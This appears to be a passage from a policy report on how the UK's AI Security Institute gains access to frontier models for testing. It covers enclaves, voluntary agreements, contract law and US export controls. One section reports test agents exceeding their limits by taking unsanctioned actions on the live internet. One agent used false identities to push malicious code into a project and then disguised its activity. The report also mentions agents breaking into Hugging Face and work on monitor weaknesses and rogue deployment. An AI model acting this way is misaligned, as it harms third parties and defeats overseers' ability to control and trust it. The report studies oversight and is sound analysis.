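The developer can watch the testers closely, though, and they have to enter their questions on its machines. It might also refuse to release notes that embarrass it, so an agreement would need to let it withhold only genuine secrets. AISI would have to send scarce specialists abroad to test most American models, and a few people in a room cannot easily supervise hundreds of long runs. *Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems* (2025) lists secure physical facilities and limits on questions among the constraints outsiders already face. It argues that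 routine scrutiny will need technical systems that can handle more tests with less bureaucracy.

### Secure enclaves

A secure enclave is a sealed area inside a computer's processor. According to *AI Security Priorities* (2026), the hardware encrypts the enclave's memory, restricts what can pass in and out, and can prove which software is running inside, which is called attestation.

1. The developer and the tester agree on the software that will load the model, put the questions to it and return the results.
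2. The enclave starts, and the hardware signs a statement that identifies the software.
3. Both sides check the statement. The developer then sends the weights and the tester sends the questions, each in encrypted form, and only the enclave can decrypt them.
4. The model answers the questions inside the enclave.
5. The tester receives the answers, or only the scores if that is what the two sides agreed. The weights stay inside until the enclave shuts down and erases them.

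*Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation* describes a small trial that OpenMined, a non-profit that develops privacy software, ran with staff from AISI and Anthropic. Anthropic provided an open-source model as a stand-in for its own, and AISI hosted a set of biology questions. The trial tested the procedure, but Anthropic would have lost nothing if the enclave had failed, because the model was already public.

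A later pilot used a proprietary model. *Double Blind Evals* (2026), published in November, reports that AVERI, a non-profit that works on AI auditing, tested Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite on unpublished questions from MLCommons, an industry body that produces AI benchmarks. Singapore's AI Safety Institute then ran a test with its own questions. According to OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*, neither evaluator could see the weights, and Google DeepMind could not see the questions or the answers. The participants believe these were the first tests of this kind on a proprietary, frontier-class model.

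This is good evidence that the method works for a fixed list of questions. However, Flash-Lite is a small, cheap model, well behind Google's best. The test also ran on Google's own cloud, and enclaves are weaker against someone with physical access to the machine. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), a survey of cryptography and AI, finds that chip makers have tended to give up resistance to physical attack in exchange for speed. The evaluators therefore had to trust Google, which owned both the model and the machines, not to tamper with the hardware. A regulator that might have a dispute with the developer would do better to have an independent host run the machines.

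Enclaves are also harder to use for testing agents. An agent may need tools, a simulated network and many hours, and each outside connection is another way for secrets to leak. Testers who receive only the scores cannot read the transcripts to find out whether the model cheated or the test was faulty. But if they receive every answer, the developer cannot tell whether someone is using the enclave for distillation. Capping the total volume of answers would reduce that risk but allow fewer runs.

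### Moving the weights to a government facility

In the fourth arrangement, the government gets its own copy of the model. The developer encrypts the weights and sends them with the software needed to run them. Officials load the model onto isolated machines, test it for as long as they like and then delete it.

If the regulator hosts the model itself, the developer cannot see or interrupt the tests, and testers can retrain the model or study its internals without asking permission each time. AISI could use its publicly funded computing, though a research supercomputer may not be secure enough to hold a developer's most valuable asset.

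A developer that gives the government a copy of its model takes on most of the risk. A thief could attack either copy, and the developer has to trust the government to guard the second one and delete it afterwards. The UK government's *Secure AI infrastructure*, a call for information from industry, lists theft of weights as one possible result of an attack. It says that protecting weights without making systems slower or less reliable raises new technical problems, and DSIT, AISI and the National Cyber Security Centre set up a joint research programme to work on them. A developer could fairly ask to see the programme's results before sending a copy.

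A government copy also goes out of date as soon as the developer changes the model, and officials would need the developer's help to run the copy well.

For most tests, a remote interface with strict limits on what the developer records would probably serve AISI best. Visits to the developer make sense when testers need to examine the model's internals. Enclaves look most promising for short sets of secret questions, especially about weapons. Moving the weights would be hard to justify unless the other three methods had failed and the possible danger was very serious.

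### When the tester loses control

These arrangements protect the developer and the tester from each other, but a test can also harm third parties. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes a cyber exercise in which this nearly happened. Between 25 and 28 July 2026, AISI ran agents 122 times on simulated networks. In 10 of those runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet, some against real people and organisations. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of the actions and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two.

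In the most serious case, a Mythos 5 agent tried to insert malicious code into a public open-source project. It researched the project's maintainers, created false identities and used them to press a maintainer to accept the code. When someone challenged the proposal, the agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless. The maintainer refused the code, and AISI found no evidence of real-world harm.

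AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access, so they did not break out of a sealed environment. It had also switched off the developers' cyber classifiers. AISI says it had accepted the risk of open internet access with earlier models and did not revisit that judgement quickly enough as models improved. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions made the task appear impossible to solve within the intended scope, but some agents misbehaved even with correct instructions.

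AISI contained the incident within about an hour of discovering it, but the behaviour had been going on since 25 July. The alert on 28 July came from general security monitoring, which detected data leaving through an anonymity network. Nobody was using a system designed to watch the agents as they worked. AISI deserves credit for publishing this account, which acknowledges that in several cases a vigilant human, rather than a technical barrier, prevented a worse result.

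Nine of Mythos 5's 43 runs, or about one in five, included unsanctioned actions. Most of these actions came from one sustained effort by a single agent, so the figure should not be taken as the model's normal rate of misbehaviour. That agent also left public messages offering to work with others on the same challenge, and later agents found and reused its accounts. The runs were therefore not independent, although the usual calculation of how many runs a test needs assumes that they are.

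Other testers besides AISI have lost control of agents. eWEEK's *UK Weighs Statutory AI Pre-Deployment Testing Amid Agent Security Incidents* (2026) also reports that, during a test that month, OpenAI's models broke into systems at Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. In a separate case, a mistake by Irregular, a private security firm, let a Meta model reach the internet and exploit a weakness in an outside service.

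The RUSI framework does not cover this danger well. It mentions models that misbehave on their own, but it concentrates on people who misuse access or make mistakes. It also assigns every technical control to the developer. In July the important controls were on AISI's own network, where neither Anthropic nor OpenAI could have applied them.

A tester that asks for a model without safeguards should therefore block internet access unless a test needs it, watch agents while they run, and be able to stop them at once. It should also warn anyone affected and submit to an outside review. AISI has promised tighter network controls and live monitoring, is checking its past tests for similar behaviour, and plans a review by METR. For now these are AISI's own commitments, and a developer deciding whether to supply a powerful model would have good reason to ask for them in writing.

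### What a technical standard could settle

With a standard, AISI and each developer would not have to negotiate the same details for every model. The most useful part of the standard might be a check on the model's identity. A developer can calculate a digital fingerprint of the weights, a short code that changes if anyone alters the file. AISI could record the code during its test and later ask for proof that the released model has the same one. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) describes a similar commercial service from Microsoft, which runs a model in an enclave and lets outsiders verify which versions of the model, its supporting software and its standing instructions are approved for use.

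However, developers often compress a model so that it costs less to run, and this changes its fingerprint even if the model behaves almost identically. A standard would have to specify which changes require a new test. It would also have to cover the filters and tools around the model, because the same weights can be much more dangerous in an agent with internet access than in a chatbot.

A minimum test time is simple to write down, but it means little without a minimum number of simultaneous runs.

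Rules on logging could let the developer record who connected, when, and how much they used the model, while only the tester kept the questions and answers. An independent reviewer could open both sets of records after an incident. Hurel and colleagues want evaluators to have policies on how to store transcripts securely and how long to keep them. These policies matter because a transcript from a model without safeguards may contain dangerous information.

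They also recommend security screening for testers and an assessment of the testing organisation before it receives access. If American developers agreed in advance to accept British security clearance, AISI could put new staff to work on a model without each company checking them separately.

Evaluators and developers should report incidents to each other. Hurel and colleagues suggest that evaluators tell the developer about a dangerous capability within a fixed number of hours, but do not propose a number. The developer should have a matching duty to tell evaluators if someone has stolen the test questions or if the model has changed during the test.

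The last item is the format of results. Canada's AI safety institute asks evaluators to give enough information for others to understand and trust their findings, in *What information should AI evaluators share?*, published by the country's industry ministry, ISED. AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) summarises this advice as disclosing aims and methods clearly while withholding sensitive material, such as questions about weapons. A common reporting form could also require the number of runs, the computing budget and the safeguards in force, so that ministers could compare models fairly.

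### Which standards exist

Most of the published guidance explains how to run a good test, and much less of it explains how a developer should provide access. When Hurel and colleagues published their framework in May 2026, no shared international standard existed for outside access to frontier models. They point out that the EU's code of practice calls for adequate access but does not define what this means in practice.

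The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (NAAIMES) has finished one piece of guidance. Its members are government testing bodies from the European Union and nine countries, including Britain and the United States. In April Liz Kendall, then Technology Secretary, said Britain would publish best practice on evaluating models in July, according to Reuters' *UK to work with other 'middle powers' on AI security, minister says* (2026). The guidance came out in July.

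NAAIMES's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) tells evaluators how to choose tests, bring out a model's full ability and keep proper records. It covers only tests that a computer can mark, which excludes most of what AISI does with dangerous models. The guidance leaves out tests of safeguards and of agents, as well as studies of whether a model helps people carry out harmful tasks. It was no help with the kind of exercise that went wrong later in July. The network plans further guidance that will focus particularly on agents.

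The NAAIMES guidance draws on and links to the initial draft of an American counterpart, a set of best practices for automated benchmark tests. NIST (2026), the US standards agency that houses CAISI, said in February that CAISI had released the draft for public comment. NIST is also working with OpenMined on tests that protect both sides' secrets, and intends the results to inform voluntary standards. That project addresses the problem of access more directly, but it is still research.

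Downing Street said on 1 December that AISI would publish details of new international standards before the next G20 meeting in Miami, due later that month. AISI did not appear to have published them in the first days of December. Downing Street said the details were for discussion, but did not say whether they would cover access to models.

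## What have agreements with developers delivered, and could they be made binding?

Voluntary agreements have let AISI test more than 30 models since 2023, some of them before release and with their safeguards removed. But they have never given it a right to test any particular model. Ministers and a developer could turn a promise of access into an enforceable contract without an Act of Parliament, but only if the developer were willing to sign. Public money probably wouldn't persuade a large American company that was unwilling.

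### What companies promised at Bletchley and Seoul

At Bletchley Park in November 2023, 28 countries and the European Union signed a declaration on AI safety that gave developers of frontier models a strong responsibility for safety, "including through systems for safety testing". No company signed it, and the governments did not specify who would run the tests or when. In a separate statement, a smaller group of governments and the leading developers agreed that governments should have a part in testing new models before and after release. They did not set a minimum depth of access or any consequence for a company that withheld a model from testing.

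The Frontier AI Safety Commitments were more detailed. Sixteen companies made them in May 2024 around the Seoul summit, and others joined later. The companies promised to assess risks before deploying a model and to consider "results from internal and external evaluations as appropriate", including those by independent evaluators, their "home governments" and other bodies those governments thought appropriate.

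A footnote defined a company's home government as the government of the country where it is headquartered. For OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI, this is the United States. AISI could therefore take part only as an independent evaluator or as a body that the US government approved. Although Britain co-hosted the summit, the text gave it no claim of its own to access the models it most wanted to test.

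The companies also promised not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below thresholds that each company sets for itself. They also promised to publish how they were keeping the commitments, except for dangerous or commercially sensitive information, but nobody can enforce any of these promises.

Whether a developer has signed an agreement has been a poor guide to how it behaves. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns for stricter AI rules, grades developers on safety. Its *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) gave failing grades to three companies: xAI, Mistral and DeepSeek. Both xAI and Mistral had signed the Seoul commitments. The grades cover much more than outside testing, so they do not prove that either company refused AISI access.

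### The memoranda with three developers

Britain has since signed memoranda of understanding with Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. These mostly cover economic growth, public services and research, with only a small part on testing.

The agreement with Anthropic came in February 2025, on the day AISI changed its name. The Sovereign AI unit, which was set up to help Britain benefit from AI, arranged it, and the UK government presented it as a way to improve public services and scientific research. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said that the company would keep working with AISI "to research and evaluate AI capabilities in order to ensure secure deployment". Anthropic could keep this promise to work with AISI while giving it a new model late, or with only black-box access.

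OpenAI's memorandum followed in July 2025. It covered possible investment in data centres and the use of AI in government, and OpenAI agreed to share technical information with AISI. Google DeepMind signed a research memorandum with AISI in December 2025 and agreed to share its models, data and ideas for joint safety work. This comes closer to model access, but sharing models for joint research is not the same as letting AISI test each new model before launch.

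None of the three memoranda sets a deadline for handing over a model or a minimum period for testing it. They do not list the operations testers may carry out, give AISI a remedy if a company refuses, or guarantee that AISI can publish what it finds. The working arrangements for individual tests may be more precise, but the government does not appear to have published them. OpenAI describes its arrangements with AISI and CAISI as voluntary.

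### What AISI has been able to test

The early results were disappointing. In April 2024, five months after the Bletchley summit, Politico reported that OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had not given AISI access to their latest models before release, though Google DeepMind had given it some access. Some of the delay may have been for practical reasons, since the institute was new and nobody had run government tests of this kind before.

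Access then improved. AISI tested 16 models in its first year, including one from OpenAI, according to MLex's *UK AI Safety Institute tests 16 models in first year*. By the end of 2024, AISI and its American counterpart had published joint pre-release tests of an Anthropic model and an OpenAI model. MLex's *AI capabilities improving fast, models still vulnerable, UK testing agency says* (2025) reported that AISI had tested more than 30 models by 18 December 2025. Testers could still get round the safeguards of every model, but it took them 40 times longer than it had two years earlier.

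OpenAI's account of its work with AISI shows how much access a developer may give voluntarily. According to TMCnet's summary, *OpenAI Deepens Security Partnerships with US CAISI and UK AISI*, AISI examined the biological safeguards on ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5 in 2025. OpenAI provided non-public prototypes, versions with some protections removed, its internal policies, and the chain of thought of the models that monitor for misuse. The two teams met weekly. AISI reported more than a dozen vulnerabilities, and OpenAI responded by changing how it enforced its policies, retraining models and making engineering fixes. OpenAI has an interest in describing the partnership favourably, but voluntary agreements can include arrangements that few statutes would specify, such as weekly meetings with engineers.

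OpenAI also gave outside assessors both early versions and final launch candidates of its o3 model, according to its answers in the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Survey Responses* (2025). It named AISI among the bodies it had worked with.

The public cannot tell how typical this is. In January 2026 an MP noted that Google DeepMind had given AISI early access to Gemini 3, and asked whether OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Meta had done the same with their latest models. According to Parallel Parliament, Kanishka Narayan replied that the government gives no "running commentary" on which models AISI can test, because of commercial and security sensitivities. He added that AISI aims to publish results where it can.

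There are legitimate reasons for this policy. A developer may not want competitors to know that a new model exists, and a hostile state might want to know which models AISI has not examined. But the policy hides refusals, which are the best evidence of whether voluntary access works. A total of 30 models does not show how many AISI tested before release, how long it had, or which models it asked for and did not get. Ministers could publish this information once a year, after the models had launched, without revealing much sensitive information.

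### Should Britain rely on goodwill?

Developers and many officials prefer voluntary access for practical reasons. A company and AISI can agree a new kind of test in days, while Parliament might take a year to amend a law. Engineers are also likely to talk more freely to a research partner than to an inspector whose notes could lead to a fine. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) argues that outside assessments confirm the company's safety claims and help it avoid blind spots, which gives it its own reason to invite testers.

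Companies have sometimes given outsiders access even when the results embarrassed them. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) says that METR had access that spring to the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, and to confidential information about how the companies used them. METR concluded that AI agents inside these companies plausibly had the ability and the motive to start a small "rogue deployment", in which agents keep running without any human knowing. In October, according to METR, one of its staff and a colleague from Redwood Research, another safety organisation, published the results of three weeks of attacks on OpenAI's system for monitoring its own agents, which exposed several new weaknesses.

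Under a voluntary system, companies choose whether to take part and when to stop. Those that welcome testers are probably the ones that already take safety fairly seriously. The tester also has a reason to soften its criticism, since it could lose access to the next model after a harsh report. *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate*, a Washington Examiner opinion piece in favour of a US bill, says that small evaluators "survive on whatever access they can negotiate". AISI has more money and prestige, but it also has to negotiate, and in September it lost access to new models for 17 days through no fault of its own.

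A guaranteed minimum of access would still leave room for candour, which is the best argument for relying on goodwill. A company required to give AISI four weeks with each new model could still invite AISI staff to weekly meetings. Concern about candour is a better argument against penalising companies for what testers find, since that might discourage them from looking hard for problems themselves.

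### The embedded evaluators

In September 2026, after OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face, Anthropic promised to bring in independent evaluators with the same access as its employees. On 12 September, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised that his company would match this. Embedded evaluators could largely address the objection that outsiders see only what a company prepares for them.

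On 16 November, OpenAI announced its first agreements, with four organisations that have quite different tasks. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes OpenAI as saying that assessors would receive "some of the same internal resources our researchers use", including source code, training data, monitoring systems and talks with staff. OpenAI linked the work to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary pledge that it and other American companies had made in September.

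| Assessor | What it will examine | What OpenAI will open | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models secretly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI would notice | Selected models and checkpoints, training data, records of training changes, monitoring systems | Only agreed models, periods and questions |
| METR | Harmful or unintended behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Checkpoints, transcripts and monitoring records from that run | One training run |
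| Transluce | The quality of OpenAI's own tests for deception and similar faults | A handful of models, selected tests, transcripts and safety documents | Six weeks, and no publication about internal-only models |
| Goodfire | The inner workings of models during training | Internal models and systems | Its findings are mainly for OpenAI's researchers |

Reinforcement learning is the stage of training in which a model learns from rewards for its answers. Transluce and Goodfire are research organisations that study how models behave and how they work internally.

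Apollo Research has the longest published engagement. It said in *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) that six of its staff would spend four months inside OpenAI. They may consult code and training data, but OpenAI can withhold material because of security risks, intellectual property or technical difficulty. According to Infobae's *OpenAI incorporará investigadores externos* (2026), OpenAI agreed not to withhold data just because it was unfavourable.

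Apollo may discuss confidential matters only with employees OpenAI has approved. It cannot publish what they tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may say so and explain how this limits its conclusions. The newsletter thezvi, which sets out these terms, welcomes the pilot but points out that none of the four assessors will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety rules.

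Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes similar terms. OpenAI approves the individual staff, decides on requests for more access, and may ask for redactions before publication. Transluce takes no payment, although OpenAI covers the computing costs. Transluce controls the text of its report and will give an unredacted version to the safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which can also hear disputes. Transluce says its access is "not comparable" to an employee's.

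Transluce, a small non-profit, will also publish what it asked for, what OpenAI declined, and how this affected its conclusions. British ministers are currently willing to tell the public less about refused access. AISI could ask for the right to publish the same information in its own agreements.

Many critics accused OpenAI of breaking Altman's promise. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety group Nightingale, said that the assessors' access was very narrow and that none of them could read the company's internal Slack messages. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) objected that OpenAI chooses many of the people its assessors may talk to and sets different terms for each organisation. It also noted that OpenAI had admitted METR's assignment was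 narrower than METR had proposed.

Three safety researchers whom OpenAI had recently fired made the same complaint. They had reason to be angry with the company, but they also knew the subject well. One of them, Tomek Korbak, had been OpenAI's technical contact for outside investigators of the Hugging Face attack.

OpenAI told NPR that no standards yet exist for embedded evaluation and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. Assessors can ask to speak to employees whom OpenAI has not already approved. Lama Ahmad, who leads the programme, said assessors would have deep access to some of the company's most sensitive tools. These are fair points for a pilot, and OpenAI has given more access than most developers have. But OpenAI promised assessors access like an employee's, and they do not have that if the company approves each conversation.

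By early December OpenAI and Apollo were arguing in public about what they had agreed. Infobae's *OpenAI y Apollo Research en disputa por el alcance de la auditoría* (2026) reports that Alex Meinke of Apollo said OpenAI had taken the entire assessment to cover only part of one model's training. Mark Chen, OpenAI's research chief, replied that Meinke had misrepresented the initial access. He said assessors had access to the company's largest training run to date, with its transcripts and monitors, and that Apollo could ask for more.

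Nightingale predicted that Apollo would probably have to report that it could not reach a conclusion. Neither side has publicly identified a specific request that OpenAI refused, so it is hard to say who is right. The dispute is still useful to anyone drafting an agreement for AISI, because two willing organisations, with specialists on both sides and months to prepare, were disputing the meaning of "scope" within three weeks.

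thezvi treats the OpenAI programme as a possible first step towards what Altman promised. Anthropic has let METR review parts of its August 2026 report on the risks of its models, and METR published its reviews in October and November. Reviewing a company's report is useful, but it is a different exercise from placing evaluators inside the company with an employee's access.

### What would make an agreement a contract

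English courts apply the usual tests to decide whether a document is a binding contract, whatever its title, so a memorandum of understanding can be binding if it meets them. Most disputes about model access would depend on three of those tests.

To decide whether both sides intended an agreement to be legally binding, a court asks what a reasonable person would conclude from their words and conduct. It normally presumes that businesses intend their agreements to be binding, but clear words can override this. In *Rose & Frank v Crompton*, which reached the House of Lords in 1924, manufacturers and their American distributor had written that their agreement was not a legal one, and the judges held that it was not binding.

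Statements of policy can fail to bind for a similar reason. In *Kleinwort Benson v Malaysia Mining Corporation* (1989), a parent company had told a bank that its policy was to keep a subsidiary able to pay its debts. The subsidiary collapsed, and the Court of Appeal held that the parent had described its policy at the time without promising to maintain it. Anyone trying to enforce Amodei's statement that Anthropic would continue to work with AISI would face much the same difficulty.

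To be binding, an agreement must be certain enough for a court to tell what each side has to do. A court will try to make sense of a commercial agreement, but it will not write the main terms. In *Walford v Miles* (1992), the House of Lords held that a bare agreement to negotiate is unenforceable, because either side must be free to withdraw. OpenAI's plan for METR to carry out a second assessment, "pending mutual agreement on the assessment scope", is probably an agreement to negotiate.

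"Adequate access" or "appropriate testing" would also be hard to interpret. Courts often use industry practice to interpret vague phrases, but there is little settled practice here. The Frontier Model Forum represents the leading developers. Its *Technical Report on Third Party Assessments* (2025) says that members have different aims for outside assessments and approach them differently, and that the lack of technical standards can make assessors' work inconsistent. A contract would do better to list the permitted operations, the number of days and the number of simultaneous runs.

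An agreement could also refer to a published standard. Transluce is using AEF-1, a set of minimum operating conditions for outside evaluators, to describe the terms of its pilot. *Frontier AI Auditing* proposes four assurance levels, from a short audit of one system to continuous checks that should work even if the developer tries to deceive the auditor. Naming a level would help a court understand what the parties intended, but the parties would still have to specify the access that level requires.

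A contract needs **consideration**, which means each side must give something in return for the other's promise. AISI could easily do this by paying £1 or by promising to report, within a fixed time, any flaws it finds. Work it has already done would not count, because it was not done in exchange for the developer's promise. The parties could instead sign a deed, a formal document that binds the person who makes it even if they get nothing in return.

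AISI could not sign a contract in its own right, because it is part of a government department and not a separate legal person. A minister would have to sign for the Crown. Ministers can generally make contracts without a specific Act of Parliament, so they could do this now.

### What a court could order

A binding contract is worth having only if its remedies are useful, and damages, the ordinary remedy, would be weak. A court awards them to put the injured party where it would have been if the other had kept its promise. If OpenAI refused AISI a test, the government might recover the wages of idle testers, but it would struggle to put a monetary value on not knowing whether a model can help build a weapon. Damages of a few hundred thousand pounds would not deter a large developer from launching on time.

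The contract could instead set a sum that the developer must pay for each breach. In *Cavendish Square v Makdessi* (2015), the Supreme Court held that such a sum is enforceable unless it is out of all proportion to the other party's legitimate interest in having the promise kept. Protection against weapons and cyber-attacks is a legitimate interest, so a court might well accept a large sum, but it would be difficult to get a developer to agree to one.

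A court can also order a company to do what it promised, which lawyers call specific performance. Judges are reluctant to do this when the court would have to keep supervising the company. In 1997, the House of Lords refused to make a supermarket chain keep an unprofitable shop open for the rest of its lease, partly because the parties might keep returning to court to argue about whether it was being run properly. Ordering a developer to support a test of its AI model over several weeks, with engineers on call, would raise a similar problem.

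Courts are much more willing to enforce a promise not to do something than a promise to act. If a developer has promised not to sell a model in Britain until AISI has tested it, a judge can grant an injunction against the sale. The order is easy to understand and check. It also makes commercial pressure favour testing, because the developer loses money each day it delays the test. A good access contract would therefore include a promise not to sell the model before it is tested, as well as a promise to give AISI access.

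An injunction might come too late if AISI learned of a model only on launch day, so the duty to give notice may be as valuable as the right to test.

### Could public money buy access?

Ministers might get a developer to sign by offering something it wants. They have three obvious candidates.

Government contracts are the simplest way to make access binding. A department can refuse to buy an AI service unless AISI has tested it. Under the Procurement Act 2023, the criteria for awarding a contract must relate to what the department is buying and be proportionate. A requirement to test the model that civil servants will use should easily meet both conditions. A demand for access to all the company's unreleased models would be much harder to justify. An American supplier could also complain if the rules treated it worse than a British one.

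The idea has some support from industry, at least in the United States, where OpenAI has published a blueprint for a federal framework that includes a "procurement gate". The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) argues that this gate, like the blueprint's audits and tests for severe risks, depends on prerequisites that the blueprint leaves unstated. Britain would face the same problem, because a department cannot make a sale conditional on passing a test until someone has defined the test and decided what counts as a pass.

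Departments also lose bargaining power once they rely on a product. If thousands of officials use a model every day and the developer gives AISI 10 days with the next version instead of 20, a minister will hesitate to cancel the contract over the shortfall.

Public computing is less promising because the largest developers have far more computing power than the British state could offer them. A grant of time on a public supercomputer could attract a university team or a start-up, and attaching testing conditions to it would be sensible, but such developers rarely build the models that worry AISI most.

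Support for data centres may offer better leverage, because companies need land, planning permission and a great deal of electricity. The government can attach conditions to grants or other financial help, and demand repayment if a company breaks them. It probably could not use planning permission to require access to an AI model for testing, because that access has nothing to do with the use of the land. For the same reason, the Supreme Court held in 2019 that a wind turbine developer's offer of money to the local community was not a proper ground for granting permission.

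Many data centres belong to specialist operators that rent space to AI companies. A condition in the operator's grant would not bind its tenant unless the operator wrote the same condition into the lease. The government's bargaining power also weakens after the data centre opens, so the condition would have to apply for as long as the support lasted.

Companies can decline any of these offers. According to a press report cited by thezvi, OpenAI considered paying more than $5 billion to acquire Goodfire, many times the £120 million that the autumn Budget set aside for AI testing and standards. A company with that much money can turn down a British grant if the conditions are inconvenient, and one with something to hide would have the strongest reason to do so. Public money is still worth using because it can make cooperative companies' vague promises precise.

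### A sample access clause

The following clause is an illustration. It assumes a developer that is willing to sign, and a contract under English law.

> 1. The Developer will notify AISI at least 30 working days before it first offers a Covered Model to any customer.
> 2. For at least 20 working days before that offer, AISI may run the Covered Model with and without its safeguards, read its full chain of thought, fine-tune it, and carry out 50 runs at once. The Developer will give AISI the full reports of its own safety tests.
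> 3. The Developer will not offer the Covered Model to customers in the United Kingdom until AISI has had this access.
> 4. AISI will report any serious flaw to the Developer within two working days of confirming it.
> 5. AISI may publish its findings and any refusal of access. It will remove trade secrets and dangerous details at the Developer's request, but not merely unfavourable findings.
> 6. If a foreign law forbids this access, the Developer will identify that law to AISI within two working days. Paragraph 3 will still apply.
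> 7. Either side may end this agreement on 12 months' notice.
>
> "Covered Model" means a general-purpose AI model that is more capable than every model the Developer has released.

The testing period is long enough to be useful. Twenty working days and the weekends between them give AISI about 620 hours. If each run takes ten hours and AISI does 50 at a time, it could complete roughly 3,100 runs. That is just enough for a 95% chance of seeing behaviour that occurs once in a thousand runs, but only if AISI spends the entire period on one scenario.

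The definition of a covered model is the easiest part of an agreement to evade. A developer could describe a new model as an update, or argue that it is better at coding but worse at chemistry and so not "more capable" overall. The parties could instead set a threshold score on an agreed test, but developers might learn to stay just below it, and the test would soon be out of date. A better definition might cover any model that outperforms its predecessors in at least one listed field, such as biology or hacking. An independent expert could settle disagreements quickly.

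The clause also does not cover models that never go on sale. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during a test, before any sale was considered. To cover internal models, the agreement would need a different trigger, such as the first time more than a certain number of staff use a model or the first time it can act without human approval.

Paragraph 3 gives AISI its best remedy, but only in the British market. A developer could launch everywhere else first, leaving British customers without a useful product while a terrorist abroad could still use the model to plan an attack on Britain. A promise to delay the launch worldwide would give more protection, but few American companies would let a British institute delay their sales at home.

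Paragraph 6 would be harder to rely on if the US government objected to a test. An English court may excuse a company from an act that has become illegal in the country where it must be performed. But a White House request, like the one that held up AISI's access in September, is not automatically a law, so the company would have to choose between its contract and the government that matters most to it. It might prefer to pay damages in London. Before signing, it would probably ask to replace "foreign law" with "foreign law or government request", which would remove the protection in the situation Britain has already faced.

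If only a British subsidiary signs, it may have no power to grant access to a model that its American parent owns, so AISI should insist on the parent's signature. Under paragraph 7, a developer that disliked a report could also give notice of termination the next day, leaving AISI with one more year of access. A longer notice period would help, but a company that regrets the agreement will interpret its definitions as narrowly as it can.

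## How did the US government come to decide what Britain may test?

American companies build most of the models that AISI wants to test, so the US government can keep a model from Britain by ordering or asking its developer to withhold it. In June 2026 the Commerce Department used export controls to cut foreigners off from two Anthropic models, and lifted the restriction after 18 days. In September the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from AISI until US agencies had reviewed them, and it reportedly dropped that request in October. AISI has since published tests of a new OpenAI model, but its access still depends on a decision that the US government can reverse.

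### The June order

Anthropic launched Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June. Mythos 5 is particularly good at finding flaws in software, and Fable 5 is a version for the general public with stronger safeguards. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), Anthropic said that AISI was one of the teams that attacked Fable 5's safeguards in the weeks before the launch. A minister told the House of Lords on 16 June that AISI had early access to both models, according to Westminster Brief's transcript, *Artificial Intelligence: National Security Implications* (2026). She said that the government had then worked with the National Cyber Security Centre to advise companies and regulators on protecting themselves. A peer claimed that AISI had found ways round the safeguards and that Anthropic had released the model regardless. The minister neither confirmed nor denied this.

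On 12 June the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, wrote to Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. News Times (2026) quotes the letter's central sentence, which required Anthropic to apply for a licence before exporting either model "to any destination worldwide" or to any foreign person. The restriction covered Anthropic's own foreign staff, and the quoted sentence made no exception for allied governments. Anthropic could not separate foreign customers from American ones at short notice, so it switched both models off for everyone.

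The US government and Anthropic disagreed about the danger. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) gives the government's case as described by David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser. He said that a trusted partner, reportedly Amazon, had shown officials how to get past Fable 5's safeguards, and that Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. Anthropic replied that the method exposed only a few minor flaws, which other public models could also find. The government has not published the technical evidence that would settle the argument.

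Lutnick eased the restriction in two steps. On 26 June he let Anthropic restore access to Mythos 5 for a list of approved organisations and for its own foreign staff, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). Anthropic described the approved group as American organisations that run or defend critical infrastructure, so AISI was probably not among them. On 30 June he removed the licence requirement for both models, according to Cyber Security News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026).

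### The legal basis

Lutnick used an "is informed" letter, in which the Commerce Department tells a company that it now needs a licence for a particular export. Such letters take effect at once, without public consultation. The department did not publish this one, but Bloomberg did on 16 June.

He relied on two provisions. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) enforces the first, section 744.22(b) of the Export Administration Regulations, which allows it to require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence bodies in certain countries, including China and Russia but not Britain. The second, section 4817(b)(1) of title 50 of the US Code, is part of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 and allows temporary controls on emerging technologies essential to national security.

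Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), a law firm's analysis, accepts that the fear of foreign military use had some factual basis. But it finds no precedent for using a rule about named countries to require a licence for every foreigner. The best defence of the wider ban is probably that a Chinese or Russian agency could use the model through someone in a third country.

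Four members of Congress, two from each party, questioned the process in *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026), a letter published by Representative Sam Liccardo's office. They asked whether the department had consulted other agencies and the public, as the same section of the Act requires before the department identifies an emerging technology. According to S&P Global (2026), BIS head Jeffrey Kessler later told a House committee that there had been no interagency review and that the law did not require one.

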